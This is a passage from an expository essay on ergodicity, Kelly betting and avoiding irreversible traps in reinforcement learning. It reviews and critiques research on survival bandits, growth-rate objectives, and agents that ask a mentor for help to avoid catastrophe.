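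The paper also reports two small robotics simulations, each with five runs. In the reacher task, an arm follows a target with its tip. After training, the experimenters lengthened one link of the arm by half. The agent trained with the transformation could still do the task, while the standard agent scored close to the minimum. In the cart-pole task, a cart keeps a pole upright. The transformation improved results only slightly there when the test used a longer pole and longer episodes.

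The cart-pole result is hard to credit to ergodicity. The agent earns 1 point for every step that the pole stays up, so all changes in its return are the same size and the transformation h should be a straight line. The delivery robot has the same problem. As long as it works, each trip on a given route adds the same number of points, so the transformation would leave it maximising its expected total. Once it is wrecked, the changes are zero and have no logarithm, so a programmer would have to leave those steps out of the fit, and the fitted curve would contain no information about the trap.

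The method also needs a complete record of returns before the agent can learn from them, so it does not suit algorithms that update after every step. The transformation h depends only on the return, but in a complex task the right transformation probably also depends on the state and the action.

### A geometric mean in the objective

Sheng and Baumann (2025), in *Beyond expected value*, leave the reward as it is and add a second term to the objective. Their agent maximises

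(1 − λ) × expected discounted reward + λ × time-average growth rate,

where λ is between 0 and 1. If returns compound at a different rate in each state, they prove that the growth rate is the average of the states' own growth rates, weighted by the share of time that the agent spends in each. The proof assumes an ergodic chain, so it excludes traps.

The agent has to estimate the growth rate from its rewards. Sheng and Baumann add up the rewards over the next N steps and take the Nth root of the sum. If the sum is negative, they take the root of its absolute value and restore the minus sign. A real growth rate would compare wealth at the end of the N steps with wealth at the start. The root of a sum depends on the unit of reward. With N = 2, for example, counting in cents instead of dollars makes the estimate ten times larger.

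This term is perhaps better seen as a way to shrink extreme outcomes. With N = 2, a gain of 100 counts as 10 and a gain of 10,000 as only 100, which makes long shots less attractive. But a loss of 10,000 also counts as only −100, ten times as bad as a loss of 100, whereas an agent that faces ruin would want to magnify large losses.

Sheng and Baumann tested the method on cart-pole with N = 5 and on Lunar Lander, a simulation of landing a spacecraft, with N = 2. They compared it with multi-step Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the value of each action from several steps of reward. Over 100 episodes, the new method had a higher median score for every value of λ above zero in Lunar Lander and for most values in cart-pole. They report that the mean score also improved. In Lunar Lander, the new method learned from separate blocks of steps and the baseline from overlapping ones, which may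 explain some of the improvement. The 2026 paper reports that the method also learns a winning strategy in the coin game with λ = 1. So far the method works only with a finite set of actions, and λ and N need tuning for each task.

### Repeated play within an episode

In *Model-Agnostic Solutions for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Non-Ergodic Contexts*, Verbruggen, Vanhoyweghen and Ginis (2026) make the agent face the same decision many times within one training episode, with each result multiplying the wealth left by the previous one. They do not change the reward or the objective.

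In the simpler task that Verbruggen and colleagues study, the agent chooses between a safe action that multiplies its wealth by a fixed factor and a risky one that multiplies it by a high or a low factor. They vary the probability of the low factor and record where the agent switches to the safe action. If the risky factors are 1.5 and 0.6 and the safe action leaves wealth unchanged, an agent that maximises expected wealth should take the risk until the chance of the low factor reaches 56%, while one that maximises growth should stop at 44%. With one decision per episode, their neural networks switched at the point that maximises expected wealth. With repeated decisions, they switched close to the point that maximises growth.

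In the other task, an agent chooses what fraction of its wealth to invest. With one round per episode, the agents learned to invest everything when the odds were favourable and nothing otherwise. When the chosen fraction applied for several rounds, they learned to invest close to the Kelly fraction, even with relatively few repetitions.

These agents still receive plain wealth as their reward, so an agent that learned its objective perfectly would invest everything in a favourable game, however many rounds an episode lasts. Verbruggen and colleagues explain that typical outcomes dominate the episodes an agent experiences. If a player stakes everything on the +50%/−40% coin for 100 rounds, about half of her expected wealth comes from games with at least 72 heads, which occur about once in 160,000 games. An agent that trains on a few thousand episodes will probably never see such a game.

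The agent learns to bet roughly as the Kelly criterion recommends because its sample of games is too small for it to estimate the true expected value. This may be useful in practice, but the result depends on the amount of training. With shorter episodes or many more of them, the agent would see some of the lucky games and should move back towards staking everything. The method is also harder to apply outside simple tasks, because the agent has to learn how its situation develops over a whole episode.

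An agent could learn to avoid ruin in the same way, through repeated play. If it stakes everything on the 60/40 coin in each of 20 rounds, only about 1 episode in 27,000 ends with any money, so nearly all its experience will be evidence against that stake. But it can go broke thousands of times in training only because every new episode restores its starting wealth.

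## Learning when a mistake can be final

A learner that cannot restart after a fatal mistake cannot use trial and error to learn which actions are fatal. If it has a budget that shrinks with each bad trial, it can survive a few and treat the losses as warnings, but each one brings it closer to ruin. Without such warnings, it may need help from someone who already knows what is safe.

### Bandits with a budget

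The multi-armed bandit is the simplest model of learning by trial. A player faces several slot machines, called arms, with unknown odds. In each round she pulls one arm and sees only that arm's reward. Her regret over a horizon of T rounds is how much less she earns than someone who always pulls the arm with the highest average reward. No pull does lasting damage, so she can try every arm many times, and good policies keep her regret growing roughly as the logarithm of T. One such policy, UCB ("upper confidence bound"), scores each arm by its average reward so far plus a bonus that is larger for arms she has rarely tried, and she pulls the arm with the highest score.

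In 2019 Perotto and colleagues posed an open problem about a player who starts with a small budget and must stop when it runs out. Riou, Honda and Sugiyama were the first to answer it, in *The Survival Bandit Problem* (2022). In their model, each reward lies between −1 and 1 and is added to the budget. Their main example is a medical trial in which the arms are medicines and the rounds are patients. An ethics committee decides in advance how much harm the trial may do before it must stop. An investor with limited capital faces a similar constraint.

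In a game that stops when the player's budget runs out, survival regret is how much less reward she earns than the best policy for her arms would earn. Riou and colleagues prove that no policy can make survival regret grow more slowly than the horizon for every possible set of arms.

### The cost of one wrong pull

Suppose a player has four units and a choice of two arms. She wins a unit 60% of the time on one arm and 40% of the time on the other, and otherwise loses a unit. She knows these odds but not which arm is which.

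If she always pulls the 60% arm, her chance of ever going broke is 19.8%, by the gambler's ruin formula. If she pulls the 40% arm once and then switches to the 60% arm for good, the chance is 23.0%. In an ordinary bandit, this mistake would reduce her expected winnings by 0.4 units, however long the game lasted. Here it also adds 3.3 percentage points to her risk of losing all future rewards, which average 0.2 units a round. Over a million rounds, the added risk reduces her expected winnings by about 6,600 units, and over two million rounds by twice as much.

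As with Kosoy's two worlds, no rule for the first choice is safe, because any rule makes her start on the wrong arm at least half the time in one of the two possible arrangements of the arms. The proof by Riou and colleagues extends this argument to any number of arms.

Collecting evidence before committing to an arm would be much worse. If she picked an arm at random each time until she was at least 95% sure which was better, she would need about 37 pulls on average. Her budget would rise and fall as in a fair coin game, and she would go broke within 37 pulls about half the time.

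### Survival first, reward later

For a long game and any sensible policy, Riou and colleagues split the expected reward into two factors:

expected reward ≈ (probability of never going broke) × (expected reward if ruin were impossible).

An ordinary bandit policy maximises the second factor. The first factor depends mostly on the early rounds. A player who survives √T rounds has usually built up a budget of roughly order √T, so her remaining risk of ruin is small. She should therefore play for survival at first and maximise reward once she is fairly safe.

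These two aims can require different arms. Suppose a quiet arm wins a unit 10% of the time, loses one 5% of the time and otherwise pays nothing, while a busy arm wins a unit 50% of the time and loses one 40% of the time. The busy arm earns 0.1 units a round on average, twice as much as the quiet one. But a player with nine units who always pulls the busy arm has a 13% chance of going broke, compared with 0.2% for the quiet arm. If she knew the odds, she would start with the quiet arm and switch to the busy one once she had enough units that going broke was unlikely.

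### A separate account for each arm

If she doesn't know the odds, she can divide her budget into accounts, one for each arm. Each arm's wins and losses go into its own account, and she may pull only arms whose accounts still have money. Riou and colleagues call such policies EXPLOIT.

She goes broke only if every account runs out. The arms' rewards are independent, so her probability of ruin is the product of the probabilities that each account would run out if she kept pulling its arm. For rewards of −1, 0 and 1 this is

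P(ruin) = product over all arms k of min(1, (lₖ/wₖ)^Bₖ),

where wₖ is the chance that arm k wins a unit, lₖ is the chance that it loses one, and Bₖ is the money in its account at the start. The order in which she pulls the arms makes no difference.

If she splits four units evenly between the 60% arm and the 40% arm, the better arm's account runs out with probability (2/3)², or 44%, and the worse arm's account is certain to run out if she keeps pulling that arm. Her probability of ruin is therefore 44%. If she knew which arm was better, she could use all four units on it, and her probability of ruin would be 19.8%.

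The same product is the lower bound on the probability of ruin. Riou and colleagues prove that any policy whose probability of ruin is below this bound for some set of arms exceeds the bound for some other set. EXPLOIT policies match the bound exactly, so they are Pareto optimal for ruin.

However, Pareto optimality is a weak reason to choose a policy. Always pulling the first arm is also Pareto optimal for ruin, because any policy that sometimes tries another arm is more likely to go broke when the first arm is good and the others are terrible. But always pulling the first arm is certain to lead to ruin if that arm loses on average. Equal accounts are a natural choice for a player with no reason to favour any arm, but the theorem does not show that they are better than other Pareto-optimal policies.

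### Returning to abandoned arms

EXPLOIT policies can miss out on reward because the player never again pulls an arm whose account is empty, even if it is the best arm and merely had an unlucky start. Riou and colleagues fix this by restarting. The player uses UCB among the arms whose accounts still have money. When her total budget passes nB², where B is the starting budget and n is a number chosen in advance, she divides it into new accounts so she can pull every arm again. She repeats this at 2nB², 3nB² and so on. If n is the logarithm of the horizon, this policy is Pareto optimal for reward when rewards are −1, 0 or 1. For other rewards between −1 and 1, this is a conjecture.

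They tested it on the quiet arm, the busy arm and a third arm that loses 60% of the time and wins 40%. Each policy played 200 games of up to 20,000 rounds with a starting budget of nine. Thompson sampling, one of the comparison policies, randomly draws plausible odds for each arm based on the evidence so far, then pulls the arm with the best draw.

| Policy | Games that ended in ruin |
|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 30% |
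| UCB | 10% |
| EXPLOIT without restarts | 5.5% |
| EXPLOIT with restarts, n = 1 | 8% |
| EXPLOIT with restarts, n = 10 (the logarithm of T) | 4.5% |
| EXPLOIT with restarts, n = 100 | 7.5% |

The differences among the last four rows are almost certainly due to chance. With three units per arm, the formula gives a ruin probability of 0.8³ × 0.5³ × 1, or 6.4%, and by the paper's bound the restarts add less than one in ten billion to that. The experiment does show that Thompson sampling goes broke far more often.

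EXPLOIT without restarts earned about as little as Thompson sampling, though it went broke much less often. This is because, by the formula, the busy arm's account has a 51% chance of running out, which leaves the player with the quiet arm at best. Over all games, she averages about 0.071 units a round, while a policy that goes broke 30% of the time but otherwise finds the busy arm averages 0.07.

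In these experiments, Riou and colleagues measure survival regret against an easier benchmark, an imaginary player who goes broke as often as EXPLOIT does and otherwise always earns the best arm's average reward. By this measure, the restarting policy's regret does grow more slowly than the horizon. But the policy still falls behind a player who knows the odds and starts with the quiet arm by about 0.006 units per round, because it goes broke in 6.4% of games and she goes broke in only 0.2%.

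### A price on ruin

A designer can also make an agent avoid ruin by attaching a cost to it. The agent of Veroutis and Godin (2024), in *Survival Multiarmed Bandits with Bootstrapping Methods*, maximises

expected change in budget − λ × probability of ruin by the horizon,

where λ says how much budget the agent would give up to avoid certain ruin.

The agent does not know either quantity, so it estimates them by bootstrapping. For each arm, it simulates 100 futures by drawing repeatedly at random from the rewards it has already received from that arm. A future in which the budget runs out counts as a loss of the whole budget plus λ. The agent averages the 100 results, adds a UCB bonus for arms it has rarely tried, and pulls the arm with the highest total. The method works for any distribution of rewards, including unbounded ones.

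Veroutis and Godin ran 1,000 simulated games, each with eight arms and 500 rounds. The arms' average rewards lay between −0.01 and 0.01, but individual rewards typically swung by around 0.1, so a starting budget of 0.5 could easily run out.

| Policy | Survived 500 rounds | Average final budget |
|---|---|---|
| UCB | 19.5% | 0.81 |
| λ = 0 | 34.6% | 1.49 |
| λ = 1 | 42.7% | 1.62 |
| λ = 10 | 69.7% | 1.72 |
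| λ = 100 | 73.6% | 1.84 |
| λ = 1,000 | 74.6% | 1.74 |

Up to λ = 100, a larger penalty for ruin raised both the survival rate and the average budget. The higher budget is surprising because with λ = 0 the agent's only goal is a high expected budget, so an agent that maximised it perfectly would have the highest average budget in the table. Veroutis and Godin explain that ruin also prevents the agent from collecting later rewards, but the objective already includes those lost rewards when λ = 0.

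A more likely explanation is that the exploration bonus pushes the agent towards unfamiliar arms even when it is close to ruin, and a large λ outweighs the bonus. A second version of the algorithm supports this. Its bonus depends on the budget, so it explores less when the budget is low. At λ = 1 it survived 62% of games, compared with 43% for the first version, and at λ = 100 the two versions did equally well.

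The comparison with UCB is less impressive than it looks. UCB's bonus was still about 1 per arm at the end of the game, while the arms' average rewards were at most 0.01, so UCB must have pulled all eight arms about equally often throughout. The new method adds a bonus of the same size to an estimate of total reward over all remaining rounds, so the bonus matters less.

Average budgets levelled off in the last 50 rounds because the agents with a penalty for ruin became more cautious as the end approached. Few rewards remained to be won, but going broke still carried the penalty λ. The delivery robot with a known retirement date instead takes its risks at the end, because its objective has no penalty for destruction beyond the deliveries it would miss.

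### Agents that must try everything

A bandit player with a budget can see how close she is to ruin, but many agents can't, and the harder they try to learn, the more danger they face. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) study agents that could be in any environment a computer can simulate. An agent is asymptotically optimal in the strong sense if, in every such environment, its expected future reward approaches the best it could still get from its current position.

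An agent can guarantee this only if it never stops exploring, since something that failed a thousand times might work the next time. Cohen and colleagues assume that the true environment does not offer nearly maximal rewards forever, because such rewards would give the agent a reason to stop exploring. They then prove that, with probability one, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event is inaccessible if the agent eventually stops getting recognisable opportunities to cause it with at least some fixed probability. The agent's own destruction is one such event. If the agent keeps getting and taking chances to do something with a 1% risk of destroying it, the risks add up without limit and it is certain to be destroyed. If it stops getting such chances, Cohen and colleagues call it incapacitated, because they argue that an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose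 a great deal of its power before it could no longer cause its own destruction.

An agent destroyed by falling into a trap still meets the definition of asymptotic optimality, because nothing it could do from inside the trap would earn more. Regret measured from the start, as in Kosoy's two-state example, does count the loss from falling in.

The theorem does not apply to agents with a weaker guarantee. Cohen and colleagues propose one called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor who can choose actions for it. The more Mentee expects to learn from a period of exploration, the more likely it is to hand over control. In the long run, it performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it defers to the mentor falls to zero.

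### Asking for help

Mentee tracks the probability of each possible environment, which is rarely practical in a complicated world. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) replaces this with a judgment about which situations are similar. In each round, the agent sees an input, such as a patient's test results, and either takes an action or asks a mentor, who shows what she would do. The round's payoff, μ, is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. The agent tries to maximize the product of all the payoffs, which is the probability of avoiding catastrophe altogether. It never observes the payoffs, because in reality people see only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was.

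Regret here is the mentor's product minus the agent's. Plaut and colleagues want total regret to approach zero as the horizon grows, which is much more demanding than the usual goal that average regret per round approach zero. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 mistakes in a million rounds, and each has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. Its average risk per round is only 1 in 100,000, but its chance of surviving all million rounds is about 1 in 23,000. They also want the agent to become self-sufficient, so the share of rounds in which it asks for help must approach zero too.

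Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of rounds in which the agent asks its mentor a question approaches zero, there are problems in which the mentor is perfectly safe but the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

In the proof, each input is a random number between 0 and 1. The proof divides this interval into many small sections and independently chooses which of two actions is safe in each. The other action carries a small risk of catastrophe, which is highest in the middle of the section. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million rounds, and the agent asks 1,000 questions. It learns the safe action in at most 1,000 sections, so it has to guess in at least 9,000. If the risk from a wrong action peaks at 1 in 20,000 and the agent guesses wrong in 4,500 sections, it has only about a 1 in 77,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout.

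### What makes help sufficient

The agent can succeed if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern the agent can learn. One of the two main assumptions Plaut and colleagues make is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that an agent could learn in an ordinary problem without catastrophes. Policies that go left below some threshold and right above it form such a class when the inputs are spread out enough. The safe actions in the 10,000 sections follow no such rule.

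Under the other assumption, local generalization, an action that is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. More exactly, the agent might face input x and take the action the mentor would take for another input x′. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe then differs from the chance with the mentor's action for x by at most L times the distance between x and x′, where L is a constant. The agent doesn't need to know L, but it must be able to tell how far a new input is from earlier ones.

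The algorithm combines two safeguards:

1. It keeps a weight for each candidate policy, asks the mentor at random from time to time, and lowers the weights of policies that predicted her answer wrongly. It then picks a policy at random according to the weights. This limits how many mistakes it makes.
2. Before acting, it looks for a similar earlier input for which the mentor chose the action it is about to take. If there is none, it asks her. This limits how dangerous each mistake can be.

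The total risk is at most the number of mistakes times the danger of each. Plaut and colleagues prove that the total risk and the share of rounds in which the agent asks a question both approach zero as the horizon grows.

Progress can be extremely slow, however. With inputs described by n numbers, the bound on questions over T rounds grows roughly as T^((4n + 1)/(4n + 2)). Ignoring constants, a million rounds need about 100,000 questions for n = 1 and about 720,000 for n = 10. The bound on regret shrinks as T^(−1/(2n + 1)) times the logarithm of T. Regret in this problem can never exceed 1, so for n = 10, again ignoring constants, the bound is uninformative until the horizon exceeds 10⁴¹ rounds. These are worst-case limits and the algorithm may do better in practice, but the theorem alone gives little assurance about an agent whose situation takes ten numbers to describe.

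The guarantee also depends on the mentor being safe. If she would eventually cause a catastrophe, an agent that matches her is not safe either. Plaut and colleagues suggest that people should perhaps avoid high-stakes applications for which no reliably safe mentor exists.

### Products and logarithms

Taking logarithms turns the agent's product of payoffs into a sum, as it does for Kelly's bettor:

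ln(μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T) = ln μ₁ + ln μ₂ + … + ln μ_T.

The payoffs take the place of the factors by which each bet multiplies the gambler's wealth, and a single payoff of zero again makes the sum of logarithms minus infinity. When each round's hazard h is small, ln(1 − h) is close to −h, so maximising that sum is nearly the same as minimising the total hazard. This is why it is unsurprising that Plaut and colleagues prove the same bound for the plain sum of payoffs as for the product.

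But if the inputs are random, a product of survival probabilities varies from run to run, and its expected value is the actual probability of avoiding catastrophe. Maximising that expected value is therefore the right goal for an agent that cares only about survival, whereas a bettor who maximises her expected wealth stakes everything.

Scoring policies by the expected logarithm of their chance of avoiding catastrophe instead can favor the more dangerous one. Suppose a policy is perfectly safe for 99% of input sequences and certain to cause a catastrophe for the other 1%. Its overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is 99%, but its expected logarithm is minus infinity. A policy with a 50% chance of catastrophe on every input sequence has an expected logarithm of −0.69, so it scores higher.

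The 2024 paper avoids this by measuring regret with the product itself. In its sequel on irreversible dynamics, Plaut and colleagues use the expected logarithm for consistency with earlier work. This requires them to assume that no payoff is exactly zero, though their main result does not depend on that assumption.

### Earning rewards in a world with traps

An agent that only avoids catastrophe may achieve nothing else. The 2024 paper left open whether a mentor could also help the agent earn high rewards in an MDP with traps, and the sequel shows that she can. It defines regret as the total reward the mentor would have earned from the same starting state minus the agent's total reward. Regret therefore includes all the reward the agent misses after falling into a trap that the mentor would have avoided. Plaut and colleagues prove that, under similar assumptions, some algorithm makes both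 the regret and the number of questions grow more slowly than the horizon. The agent starts with no knowledge of its environment and is never reset, and the number of possible states can be infinite.

The proof reuses the algorithm for avoiding catastrophe without changing it. The agent never sees the payoffs, so its behaviour cannot depend on them, and the safety guarantee holds for every set of payoffs that satisfies local generalization. Plaut and colleagues can therefore choose payoffs that represent the probabilities of moving between states. An algorithm that does well for all of these payoffs must keep the agent close to the course the mentor would have taken, so the agent earns nearly the same rewards as the mentor would.

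High-dimensional problems are still difficult. The bound on regret grows roughly as T raised to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2), so for n = 10, halving the average regret per round can take about four million times as many rounds. Earlier bounds by Kosoy and by Maillard and colleagues do not worsen with dimension in this way, but they apply only to a finite number of states and grow in proportion to that number.

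The agent in the sequel also aims only to match its mentor. Plaut and colleagues note that Kosoy's agent can eventually do better than a mediocre mentor if the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one. Such a mentor needs to know which actions are traps, but not which action is best.

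## Growth as an objective for agents that face traps

An agent could choose its policy as a Kelly bettor chooses her stake, by maximising the expected logarithm of its wealth and counting a trap as zero wealth. The designer then doesn't have to decide how bad ruin is. If some policy is certain to avoid every trap, this works as a strict safety rule, because that policy has a finite score and every policy that might lead to a trap scores minus infinity. For example, a safe policy that shrinks wealth by 1% a round would beat one that grows it by 50% a round with a one-in-a-trillion risk of ruin.

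### When no policy is safe

The rule cannot rank policies if every policy carries some risk of ruin, because they all score minus infinity. An agent that rules out no environment always faces this problem, since for any action, including waiting, it can describe an environment where that action is fatal. This holds even if the agent gives each of these environments only a 1 in 10³⁰ chance of being real. The problem can arise with just two environments, as it does for Kosoy's agent, which does not know which of its two actions ends its rewards.

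Pascal's wager has the same problem with the sign reversed. Blaise Pascal argued that a person should try to believe in God, because even a small chance of an infinite reward outweighs any finite cost. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* describes Duff and Hájek's objection that tossing a coin to decide whether to believe also has an infinite expected reward, since half of infinity is still infinity. So does ignoring the argument, if there is any chance of ending up believing anyway. If infinite losses are also possible, the expected value becomes infinity minus infinity, which is undefined.

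A defender of the growth criterion can reply that a risk which is the same under every policy should not affect which policy the agent chooses. If a bookmaker is equally likely to run off with a bettor's money whatever she stakes, she can ignore that risk and choose the stake that grows her money fastest while he is still around. This reply works here and for dangers the agent can't influence, such as an asteroid strike, but it does not help if some policies are riskier than others.

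Philosophers have proposed several ways to break ties between options with infinite value. Schlesinger's rule, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager*, is to choose the option with the highest probability of the infinite reward. Bartha's *Taking Stock of Infinite Value* (2007) gives this rule some of the theoretical support it lacked by using relative utilities to compare such options. Other philosophers use number systems in which half of an infinite number is smaller than the whole. The post *VNM expected utility theory* discusses Hausner's lexicographic utility, in which a less important goal matters only when options tie on a more important one.

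Applied to ruin, these repairs all favour the policy with the lowest probability of ruin. Growth then matters only between equally safe policies, so the agent would give up any amount of growth to lower its probability of ruin by one in a trillion. The agent also has to choose a time horizon, because if every policy has a constant positive hazard, ruin is certain under all of them in an endless game and the policies tie again.

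### The continuity axiom

Expected utility theory derives utility functions from axioms about preferences. Treating an outcome as infinitely bad violates one of these axioms, continuity. If a person prefers A to B and B to C, continuity requires that some gamble between A and C be exactly as good to her as getting B for certain.

Let A be $110, B be $100 and C be ruin, and suppose an agent's utility is the logarithm of its money. If ruin leaves the agent with $1, it is indifferent between $100 for certain and a gamble with a 98% chance of $110 and a 2% chance of ruin. If ruin leaves it with one cent, the break-even chance of ruin is 1%. If ruin leaves it with a ten-billionth of a dollar, the break-even chance is still about 0.3%, because the logarithm falls slowly.

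If ruin leaves her with nothing, there is no break-even chance. She prefers the $110 when it carries no risk of ruin, but any risk makes the gamble worth minus infinity, so she then prefers the $100. No utility function with finite values can represent a preference that jumps like this.

That does not prove the preference irrational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Hájek has argued against treating continuity as a requirement of rationality. A commenter on the LessWrong post *why you must maximize expected utility* imagines someone who wants to save lives but will not accept any probability of infinitely many people being tortured forever. Many people might share that preference. But a company that sends out a delivery robot accepts some chance of losing it in return for ordinary profits, so its preferences about that loss satisfy continuity. For losses of this kind,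 a very large but finite penalty is the better model.

### Three policies

Suppose an agent has three policies, called idle, cautious and bold. Each has a steady growth rate while the agent survives and a constant hazard of ruin, which is permanent and leaves the agent with nothing.

| Policy | Growth per round | Hazard per round | Chance of surviving 100 rounds | Survivor's wealth after 100 rounds (start = 1) | Expected wealth after 100 rounds |
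|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0% | 0.1% | 90% | 1 | 0.9 |
| Cautious | 1% | 0.2% | 82% | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Bold | 5% | 2% | 13% | 148 | 19.7 |

The expected logarithm of wealth is minus infinity for all three policies, so it cannot rank them. An agent that minimises its hazard chooses the idle policy, and one that maximises either expected wealth or growth given survival chooses the bold one. None of these objectives leads an agent to choose the cautious policy, though it more than doubles a survivor's money in 100 rounds and is only slightly riskier than idling.

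Another possible score is growth minus k times hazard, where the designer chooses k. The table gives this score in percentage points per round.

| k | Idle | Cautious | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.1 | 0.8 | 3 |
| 5 | −0.5 | 0 | −5 |
| 20 | −2 | −3 | −35 |

Cautious scores higher than bold if 1 − 0.2k > 5 − 2k, which means k is above about 2.2. It scores higher than idle if 1 − 0.2k > −0.1k, which means k is below 10. The agent therefore chooses cautious only if k is between about 2.2 and 10.

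### Floors under the logarithm

A designer who wants to keep the logarithm might put a floor under it, so that ruin counts as a very large loss instead of an infinite one. This amounts to choosing k. Suppose ruin counts as keeping a fraction e⁻ᵏ of current wealth. In a round with growth g and hazard h, log wealth rises by g with probability 1 − h and falls by k with probability h. The expected change is

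(1 − h) × g − h × k,

which is close to g − kh when g and h are small. With k = 2.2, ruin is as bad as losing 89% of one's wealth, and with k = 10 it is as bad as losing 99.995%. The cautious policy is best for an agent whose judgement of ruin lies between these two.

The floor could also be a fixed sum, such as $1. For an agent that looks one round ahead, k is then the logarithm of its current wealth in dollars. The agent chooses the bold policy below about $9, the cautious policy from there up to about $22,000, and the idle policy above that. Lowering the floor to one cent divides both thresholds by 100. An agent with $1,000 would then idle instead of choosing the cautious policy, although its opportunities and risks are the same.

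With a fixed floor on wealth, the long-run growth rate still doesn't distinguish the three policies. Ruin remains permanent, so under every policy the agent almost surely ends up at the floor. Its growth rate is then the log of the floor minus the log of its starting wealth, divided by the number of rounds, which goes to zero as the number of rounds grows. All three policies therefore have a long-run growth rate of zero, where without the floor it was minus infinity.

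Replacing the logarithm with a power of wealth, such as the square root, has the same effect as choosing k. If utility is wealth raised to a power a between 0 and 1, ruin has a utility of zero, and each round multiplies expected utility by (1 − h) × eᵃᵍ. The logarithm of this factor is about ag − h, or a × (g − h/a), so k is 1/a. Expected wealth gives k = 1. The square root gives k = 2 and narrowly favours bold, while the cube root gives k = 3 and favours cautious. As a approaches zero, k grows without limit.

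The growth criterion still requires a judgement of how bad ruin is, in the form of a parameter. Sheng and Baumann's weight λ is a similar parameter, which the designer has to tune. Expected utility theory doesn't set the parameter's value either. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out in his essay *On expected utility* that the theory requires choices to be consistent but doesn't determine which risks are worth taking.

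Defenders can fairly reply that k is sometimes a matter of fact. If replacing a wrecked robot would take 90% of its owner's wealth, the loss lowers log wealth by 2.3, so k is 2.3. But the wreck is then an expensive setback rather than an irreversible loss, and the Kelly criterion already accounts for expensive setbacks.

### What counts as wealth

The delivery robot's rewards add up instead of compounding. Peters and Adamou suggest additive dynamics for a worker with a wage and no savings, and multiplicative dynamics for someone with a lot of invested money. The robot resembles the worker, so the theory implies that it should maximise expected reward. Doing so is enough to keep it out of the crowd if its horizon is long.

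Using the logarithm of the robot's total score anyway would give odd results. Suppose it starts with 100 points and earns 80 on each safe trip. The first trip raises the logarithm of its score by 0.59 and the 101st raises it by only 0.01, though the two deliveries are equally useful. The starting balance is also arbitrary. More importantly, destruction does not take the score to zero. A robot destroyed after 100 trips still has 8,100 points, which has a finite logarithm. Ruin for the bettor means zero wealth, but a trap usually ends an agent's future rewards without removing those it has already earned.

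The designer could instead treat the reward the agent can still earn as its wealth. A trap that lowers the best possible reward from 1 point a round to 0.9 then lowers the logarithm by about 0.1, and a trap that ends all reward lowers it to minus infinity. The logarithm therefore separates mild traps from fatal ones. A square root would also separate them, but it would make the fatal trap only finitely bad. Since nothing compounds here, the dynamics give no reason to prefer the logarithm.

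The case for the growth criterion is stronger when an agent's results affect what it can do next. Baumann and colleagues note that many biological and chemical processes grow multiplicatively. A program that reinvests trading profits or manages a growing cell culture has a natural quantity to put inside the logarithm. For such an agent, the criterion is a good guide to how much fluctuation to accept. If the agent can't eliminate the risk that someone closes the account or the culture becomes contaminated, the criterion still needs a value of k for that risk.

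### Whether a trap gives warning

A Kelly bettor on the 60/40 coin who starts with $100 needs at least 21 losses to fall below $1. She sees each loss, and if all 21 come in a row, her stake falls from $20 on the first toss to 23 cents on the last. Under the rule, she bets fewer dollars as she approaches zero, without having to recognize that she is in danger.

Many traps give no such signal. Just before its last trip through the crowd, the delivery robot has the same battery, score per trip and record of success as on other days. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) observe in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* that by the time evidence of ruin arrives, it is too late to avoid it. Their example is a coffee cup on a table. Small earthquakes do not damage the cup, however many there are, but one large earthquake breaks it. Inspecting the cup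 after a thousand small tremors would therefore reveal little about the next one.

A long record without accidents is some evidence of safety, but collecting it is dangerous. To rule out a hazard of 1% per trip with 95% confidence, the robot needs 299 trips without an accident. If the hazard is 1%, the robot has a 95% chance of being destroyed during those trips. Making the test more reliable also makes it more dangerous, because the only evidence that the trips are unsafe would be the robot's destruction.

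Some traps give warning signs, such as near misses or a falling battery, and an agent can treat these as it would a shrinking budget. Other agents' accidents can also warn it. Baumann and colleagues mention methods that assume an agent might reach a state with no way back, and limit its exploration to a region from which it can return. A mentor can supply the same kind of knowledge. All of these help an agent find out where the traps are, whereas maximising growth does not, because the criterion takes the probabilities as given.

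A rule that limits every loss can still protect against unknown dangers. Taleb and colleagues recommend the 1/n rule, under which an investor splits her money equally among n funds instead of calculating the ideal proportions. If a bettor splits her money equally among ten bookmakers and one unexpectedly disappears, she loses 10%. Her log wealth falls by about 0.1, whereas it would have fallen to minus infinity if that bookmaker had held all her money, so splitting turns a trap into an ordinary loss. This works only if she can divide what is at risk and the bookmakers don't disappear together.

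### One run or many copies

An agent that exists in many copies may be able to divide the risk in the same way. In the lecture slides *Time for a change*, Peters (2012) described the ensemble average as "relevant to the collective(?)" (the question mark is his). The ensemble average is relevant to a fleet whose members share their wealth.

Suppose 1,000 copies of an agent follow the bold policy, their failures are independent, and the surviving copies pay to replace the lost ones after every round. In each round the fleet gains 5% and loses about 2% of its wealth to failures, so it grows by about 3%. With the cautious policy it would grow by 0.8%, and with the idle policy it would shrink by 0.1%. These growth rates are the scores for k = 1. An owner who maximises the fleet's long-run growth should therefore choose bold, even though a single agent with the same aim would almost certainly go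 broke by doing so.

If lost copies are not replaced, the advantage is temporary, as it is for any finite group of bettors. About 133 of the 1,000 copies survive 100 rounds, but almost certainly none survive 1,000.

Shared failures can make a thousand copies no safer than one. If a single software flaw destroys every copy at once, with the same 2% chance per round, expected wealth after 100 rounds is still 19.7 per copy. But the chance that nothing remains is 87%, compared with less than 1 in 10⁶¹ if the copies fail independently. Because expected wealth is the same in both cases, an agent that maximises it would be indifferent between them.

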